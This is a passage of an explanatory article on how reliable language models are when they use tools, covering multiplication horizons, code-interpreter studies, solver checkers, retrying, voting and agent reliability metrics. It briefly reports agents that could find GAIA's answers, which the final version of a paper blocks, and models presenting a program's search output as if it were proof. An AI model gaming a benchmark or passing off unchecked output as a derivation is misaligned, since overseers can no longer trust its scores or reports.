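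Sato also tested the older Qwen2.5 family on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Wrong products | Zero-error horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 2,360 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 2,032 | 15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 668 | 22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 287 | 26 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 140 | 33 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 141 | 42 |

Accuracy and the horizon respond to different things. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 17 points and 72% of the errors disappeared, but the horizon rose only from 20 to 22. The horizon then rose by 9 between 32 and 72 billion parameters, while accuracy stayed the same.

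This happens partly because the number of products grows with the square of the problem size. If errors were spread evenly at a rate e, the chance of reaching a horizon of at least n would be (1 − e) raised to the power n². At an error rate of 1.4%, that chance falls to about one half at n = 7. Cutting a small error rate to a quarter of its value would only double the size a model could reach with the same probability.

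The 32- and 72-billion-parameter models get much further than 7, so their errors must be concentrated on larger numbers. Sato attributes this to small models mostly remembering products, while large ones calculate them. Gaps in memory can occur with numbers of any size. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 1 × 21 as 42. Calculation mistakes are more common when there is more to carry, as in 34 × 29, where the 32-billion-parameter model gave 1,006 instead of 986.

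Two of Sato's measurements support this. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, correct answers had a correlation of 0.27 with how often a product appears in a large collection of web text. In the largest model, the correlation was 0.04. The share of errors that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, as happens when a person forgets to carry a digit, rose from 58% to 90%.

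The horizon is unstable because a single mistake determines it. A model with a horizon of 100 would fall to 9 if a small change made it fail one product of size 10. The horizon also depends on the prompt's wording. Over five prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 10 to 20 with a mean of 15.2, while the 7-billion-parameter model's mean was 21.8. The increase from 20 to 22 therefore comes from the prompt on which the smaller model did best, and the average increase was larger. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in a warning signal and recommends using the lowest horizon from several prompts.

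Accuracy also depends on the range tested. If a test stops at 20 × 20, the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters both score 100%. If it goes on to 99 × 99, the smaller one makes almost five times as many mistakes. The horizon doesn't depend on this choice, but finding it requires testing every instance. That soon becomes impossible for richer problems, since even ten labelled points can form about 35 trillion different graphs.

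#### Horizons with a calculator

Sato notes that a model with a calculator might have an infinite horizon for multiplication. But it could still misuse a result, or skip the call on small numbers and make a mistake. For example, it might multiply forty-digit numbers correctly but get 34 × 29 wrong.

Delegation can raise accuracy while shortening the horizon. If a model with a calculator miscopies one product in a thousand, whatever the size, its accuracy is 99.9%, compared with 98.6% for the unaided 72-billion-parameter model. But because its errors are equally likely at every size, its chance of getting every product right up to 26 × 26 is only 0.999⁶⁷⁶, or 51%, and its chance of matching the unaided model's horizon of 42 is 17%. The calculator is still the better choice for most users because it makes far fewer mistakes, but they can no longer assume that small inputs are safe.

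### Harder problems from users

A system can become more accurate at every problem size and still give a larger share of wrong answers, because the problems people give it may get harder. Someone who knows that a model can't plan a delivery route with 500 stops won't ask it to. Once the model can call a solver, that person may start sending it such problems every day.

This made-up example has two kinds of input, and every failure is a wrong answer.

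| | Accuracy on small inputs | Accuracy on large inputs | Share of large inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 20% | 10% | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5% |
| After | 99% | 60% | 50% | 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 60 = 79.5% |

The wrong-answer rate rises from 12.5% to 20.5%, even though the new system is better on both kinds of input. If users had kept sending the old mix, overall accuracy would have risen to 95.1%. If they had sent the new mix to the old system, accuracy would have been 57.5%. Overall accuracy falls whenever large inputs make up more than about 29.5% of the total.

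ReLoop's results show that the effect can occur with less dramatic numbers. With the full method, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 79.8% on MAMO-ComplexLP and from 22.6% to 31.1% on RetailOpt-190. If a company adopted the method while its problems shifted from nine tenths MAMO-ComplexLP-type problems to an even split between the two types, its overall accuracy would fall from 66% to 55%.

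Even when the mix of requests stays the same, the number of wrong answers can grow as accuracy improves, because people may send more requests. At 87.5% accuracy, 1,000 requests produce 125 wrong answers. If accuracy rises to 95.1% and the better results attract 5,000 requests, 245 answers will be wrong.

A benchmark with a fixed set of instances can't reveal either effect, and a company's records may show a decline that didn't happen. Reporting accuracy separately for each range of sizes solves the first problem. The shares in these examples are invented, and finding the real ones would require records of what people asked before and after a system improved.

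### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A correct answer also raises accuracy when the argument behind it is poor. This is harmless in some uses, such as finding a driver the shortest route. In mathematics or engineering, however, a result that a program has confirmed for a few hundred cases may be false in general. For example, a program that tested the formula n² + n + 41 for every n from 0 to 39 would find only prime numbers, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

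Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied whether access to code makes models rely on such checks. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter.

One problem was to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found one set by algebra, then used a program to search up to some limit. The program found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests" there are no others.

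The answer is correct, and a short argument would have completed the proof. If the smallest number is n, the two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The sum is larger than the third product for every n above 6, so the program only had to check six cases.

#### Judging the solutions

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared the reasoning only where the final answers were correct. GPT-5 judged a model's solutions with and without code, shown in random order, and scored each for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. The solution with fewer errors won. GPT-5 also listed the steps of a reference solution that were missing from each answer.

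| Model | Accuracy, without → with code | Wins, without / with code | Missing steps, without → with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 56.0% / 44.0% | 38.8% → 43.8% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 49.0% / 50.9% | 45.5% → 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 41.3% / 58.6% | 50.9% → 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 54.4% / 45.6% | 48.1% → 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 58.6% / 41.4% | 45.7% → 49.9% |
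| Average of all seven | 37.8% → 43.3% | 52.4% / 47.6% | 46.2% → 48.8% |

Using code raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average but made the reasoning slightly worse. Arithmetic mistakes became less common, while unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions became more common in nearly all cases. One would expect this if the interpreter does the calculations and the model gives their results in place of an argument.

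The two models that gained the most accuracy don't fit this pattern well. The judge preferred o4-mini's solutions with code slightly more often than those without, and Claude Opus 4's clearly more often, though both models left out more reference steps when they used code. So the evidence doesn't show that larger gains from code come with worse reasoning.

The measure of missing steps counts a valid solution as incomplete if it takes a route that the reference doesn't include. Also, if each average covers every problem a model solved in that condition, the averages with code include harder problems that the model couldn't solve without code. Including these problems could by itself increase the share of missing steps.

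GPT-5 chose the problems and judged the solutions, including its own. In a trial on 40 problems, two human annotators both agreed with 76% of its decisions that Python was useful but not sufficient, so some of the problems probably needed little reasoning beyond the code.

For each model, the researchers also read ten solutions that had correct answers but looked especially suspicious by their automatic measures. In 54.3% of these, they found that the model had used the program's output in place of necessary reasoning. The rate among all correct solutions is probably much lower, because the researchers picked the most suspicious cases.

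The more calls a solution made to the interpreter, the worse it tended to compare with the same model's solutions without code. The researchers take this as a sign that relying on the interpreter weakens reasoning. But the number of calls need not be the cause, since problems that invite many calls may also be the ones where a search is easiest to mistake for a proof.

Researchers tried to correct this behaviour in GPT-4.1 by instructing it to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the model's usual solutions with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same final result, one with a fuller derivation and one that relied on the program's output. Because the results matched, the model could learn to explain more without learning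 to avoid code. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

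## How far checking, retrying and voting reduce the errors

Developers can lower the rate of wrong answers by checking a model's output, retrying, or taking a vote among several attempts. Checking helps only if it detects wrong answers, and retrying or voting helps only if the attempts don't all fail on the same instances.

### What each check can catch

Suppose a print shop has one printer, free from 9:00, and three jobs. The posters take 2 hours, the books 3 and the flyers 1, but the text for the flyers doesn't arrive until 12:00. The shop wants to finish everything as early as possible, so a language model writes a program for a solver.

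| Failure | In the print shop | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error or crash | The program stops without a schedule | Running the program |
| Output breaks the program's constraints | Posters and books overlap | Comparing the schedule with those constraints |
| Wrongly stated problem | The flyers start at 11:00 | Comparing the schedule with the original request |
| Valid but not optimal | The last job ends at 16:00 | Finding a better schedule, or a proof that none exists |

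A wrongly stated problem is the hardest of these to notice. If the flyers can't be printed before 12:00 but the model writes 11:00 into the program, the solver might schedule the posters from 9:00 to 11:00, the flyers until 12:00 and the books until 15:00. A checker built from the program's own constraints accepts this schedule, because no jobs overlap and the flyers start no earlier than 11:00. The solver also correctly proves that no schedule can end before 15:00. Even comparing the finishing time with the right answer wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a correct schedule also ends at 15:00.

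The checker has to get the 12:00 from a source other than the program, such as the shop's order system. A second reading by a language model is less reliable because it can repeat the mistake, just as independent programs sometimes repeated the wrong answer in a reasoning trace.

In the CP-SynC-XL experiments, Wang and colleagues compared every answer with a reference program that contained the true constraints. When the three models wrote Python with OR-Tools, 837 of their 939 wrong answers (89%) conflicted with those constraints, and 87 (9%) were valid but not optimal. For GPT-5.3-Codex, rejecting the conflicting answers would have cut the wrong-answer rate from 8.3% to about 1% and raised fidelity from 89% to almost 99%. Accuracy would have stayed at 70.2%, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves the problem unanswered.

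Few users have a reference program, but a person can write a checker once for a problem that comes up every week. Checking a schedule usually takes much less code than producing the schedule.

Many systems only run the program and return any error message to the model. Peran and colleagues report that this addresses just the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. They add that models asked to correct themselves may switch back and forth between right and wrong formulations. *SemOPT* (2026) uses the term "semantic errors" for wrongly stated problems, like the one in the print shop. In CP-SynC-XL, further revising Python programs that already ran on a small instance changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.5 percentage points.

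### Testing a program without knowing the answer

Changing the input data can reveal some semantic errors. If the text for the flyers arrived at 20:00, no correct schedule could end before 21:00. A program that ignored the arrival time would still produce a schedule ending at 15:00, which shows that the program is wrong even if nobody knows the best schedule. A program that included the constraint but had the wrong hour would pass, because the test replaces the hour.

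Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed a set of tests that change a number in a problem and check how the program's result responds. The number's role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, limits how the best value can change. For example, more capacity can't make the best plan worse, and the cheapest plan must cost nothing when all requirements are zero. In one case, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the result from 3,540 to 3,890, so the program had to be wrong.

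ReLoop's test for missing constraints can raise a false alarm if a constraint didn't matter for that data. Li and Hai found that it flagged 54.9% of correct programs, while their own tests flagged none. Their tests detected 56.1% of the main formulation errors they had planted and 40.4% of the planted errors that left the optimal value unchanged. A full check takes about 25 solver calls of a few milliseconds each.

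Tests of this type cannot catch a wrong constraint that never affects the best plan in any test, and they often miss a consistent unit error in a single number. They also avoid false alarms only when each number's role is known. When a language model extracted the roles from the text, only 23.2% of the alarms on programs with the right optimal value came from real defects, though a further consistency check removed most of the false alarms. Using these tests to choose among several programs worked about as well as a majority vote.

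*VeriSimpl* (2026) also uses the solver for checking. The solver generates questions about a program that are simplified enough for the language model to reason through.

### Retrying with a perfect checker

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. A model that fails with probability p can try up to k times, and the system fails only if every try does. If the tries are independent, the probability of this is

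P(all k tries fail) = p · p · … · p = p^k

If each try independently has a 20% chance of failing, all three tries fail 0.8% of the time. When that happens, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

In practice, some instances are harder than others. Suppose the model always fails on 10% of instances and fails one time in nine on the rest. A single try still fails 20% of the time, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that k tries all fail is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^k.

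| Tries | All instances equally hard | 10% always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Tries after the second remove almost no further errors. If each try at an instance fails independently with probability p, all k tries fail with probability p^k. More generally, the average of p^k over instances is never less than the average p raised to the power k, so a calculation from the average failure rate alone gives the lowest possible error rate after retrying.

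Switching to another model may not help, because different models can misread a problem in the same way. On a kidney-exchange problem in CP-SynC-XL, the three models gave 37, 36 and 35 wrong answers with OR-Tools. All of them recorded an unmatched pair as matched with itself, which the reference rejects. In another problem, a buyer may skip cities, but both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex required a visit to every city. Each model wrote one program per problem, so these counts come from a few shared misreadings. For the kidney exchange, a clearer description of the output format would probably help more than any number of retries.

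Most checkers also let some wrong answers through. Let f be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and suppose it still accepts every correct one. Each try produces an accepted correct answer with probability 1 − p, an accepted wrong one with probability p·f, and a rejection otherwise. If tries are independent, repeating the rejected ones doesn't change the ratio of correct to wrong answers, so

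fidelity = (1 − p) / (1 − p + p·f)

for any number of tries. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.5, fidelity is 89%. One try gives 80% correct, 10% wrong and 10% missing answers, while three tries give 88.8%, 11.1% and 0.1%. Retrying therefore raises accuracy and the wrong-answer rate together, and only a better checker raises fidelity.

### Voting on one move at a time

Voting can correct mistakes without a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made separate requests for each move to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't produce a long reasoning trace. Each prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The prompt therefore didn't fill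 up with earlier moves. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same in preliminary tests.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with each other. A particular sequence in which the right answer wins by k + j votes to j has probability p^(k+j) · (1 − p)^j. If every vote in it is reversed, the wrong answer wins, and the probability is (1 − p)^(k+j) · p^j. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is, so

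P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The chance of a perfect solution in s moves is this probability to the power s. The average number of votes per move is about k/(2p − 1). The table applies these formulas to the puzzle with 20 disks and a target of at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution.

| Error rate per vote | Lead needed (k) | Votes per move | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
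| 0.2% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead in votes. At an error rate of 1%, a lead of four is enough for about 4.9 million moves and a lead of five for about 490 million. The total number of model calls grows in proportion to s · ln s, where s is the number of moves.

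The system has to vote on small steps. If each answer covered 1,000 moves at the same 1% error rate per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and two answers would almost never agree.

Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3, and the run had no errors. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 0.1% of short answers were wrong, but the rate rose to around 10% beyond 700 tokens. Discarding these answers also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is more harmful to voting than scattered mistakes are.

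Voting works reliably only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one on every move. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer has 0.6, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes (k = 3), and even less often when the required lead is larger. Before the full run, the researchers tested 10,000 random moves twice and found none that was wrong both times. This makes widespread repeated errors unlikely, but a sample of 1% of the moves could easily miss a few difficult ones. In the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

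*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes this voting as random redundancy, as opposed to a rule that settles a step with certainty. For the Tower of Hanoi, certainty is easy to get, because a short program produces every move exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the puzzle to test how reliably models can carry out long procedures. Voting is of more practical interest for problems that no such program can solve.

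### Tasks without a known decomposition

The puzzle was already divided into steps, and the prompt gave the model the strategy. In an early extension, Meyerson and colleagues had the model find the steps itself. In some requests, the model split a problem into two simpler ones and stated how to combine the results. In others, it voted on the proposed splits, or solved the smallest parts and voted on how to put them together. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication has well-known decompositions that models have seen many times, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on problems that nobody has yet broken into steps.

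The task of writing a schedule for a solver can be partly broken down by translating one constraint at a time. Voting on each translation could remove an occasional miscopied time. It couldn't restore a constraint missing from the list of steps, and if most attempts misread a sentence the same way, the misreading would win the vote. Dropped constraints and shared misreadings were common in CP-SynC-XL, so voting will probably help more with copying than with interpretation.

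### Measuring consistency and robustness

Retries and votes work best when a model fails on different instances in different runs, but a single accuracy score doesn't show whether it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues propose twelve measures of how agents fail in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times.

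If an agent succeeds on a share q of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2q − 1)². This is 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Low consistency makes a single run less predictable, but it also means that retrying can help when someone can check the results. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have 60% accuracy, but their consistency is 1 and 0.04. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but retrying won't help it. With a perfect checker and five independent tries, the second agent would fail only about 1% of the time.

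Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail at random, changed field names and date formats, and paraphrased the instructions. Most models handled tool failures and new formats well, but many did worse on paraphrased instructions, especially on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success.

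Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

These two ranges are hard to compare. Robustness is between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, which leaves little room for improvement. Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistency, while one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. The preprint also made consistency look worse than it was, because its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The final version corrects this and blocks several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, and its overall conclusion is the same.

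An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for a checker. The tracker gives the chance that an agent is more confident on a task it solved than on one it failed. This chance ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54.

#### Objections

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that current agents are on track for this. They concede that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend were linear, agents would be fully reliable in three years, but the researchers expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

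A reviewer on PREreview points out that the experiments held fixed the number of retries, the fallbacks and the points where a person steps in, although these are the main ways developers make agents reliable. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a well-designed system could achieve with the same models.

Retrying a task doesn't undo the actions an agent has already taken. In τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, and a second attempt doesn't recover money the first one paid out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore adds recoverability to the qualities developers should measure in such agents.

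### When to force the call

Developers can require a tool call instead of leaving the choice to the model, which removes one source of variation. This raises accuracy only if tool calls would be more accurate than unaided reasoning on the instances where the model now skips them.

Forcing the model to call the algorithm slightly lowers accuracy if calls succeed 95% of the time and the model skips only instances that it solves 99% of the time unaided. A developer can compare forced and optional calls on a sample at each problem size, then force the call from the size at which forcing is more accurate.

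A fixed rule for calling a tool works best when ordinary software can recognize the type and size of a problem and the call is simple and well tested, as with multiplying long numbers. It works badly when the model can't use the tool, as with Llama 3.2 3B and the calculator, or when the model writes a program that only evaluates the model's own guess, as in Game 24. The rule also has to cover what the program does when it runs. Wang and colleagues required programs to stop with an error if the solver was unavailable, so that they couldn't switch to another method without reporting it.

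Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, let the model choose its tools but used the prompt to influence the choice. The prompt gave each tool a penalty (the paper's term is "cost"), which was low for a calculator and high for tools that are unreliable or hard to inspect. The model then proposed up to four solutions and chose the one with the lowest penalty among those it expected to be accurate. The average penalty of GPT-4's solutions fell from 25.1 to 13.5 on questions of medium difficulty but stayed at about 30 on hard ones. The researchers report that accuracy improved on most questions. But the models are old, and the lower penalty mainly shows that they followed the instruction to reduce it. The models also calculated the penalties in text, where they could make mistakes that a rule in ordinary software would avoid.

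Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents could explore different strategies during development but follow a fixed plan once in use. For the print shop, a model could write the scheduling program once, and a person could test it against an independent checker on small and large sets of jobs. The shop would then run the same program every day, taking job lengths and arrival times directly from its order system.
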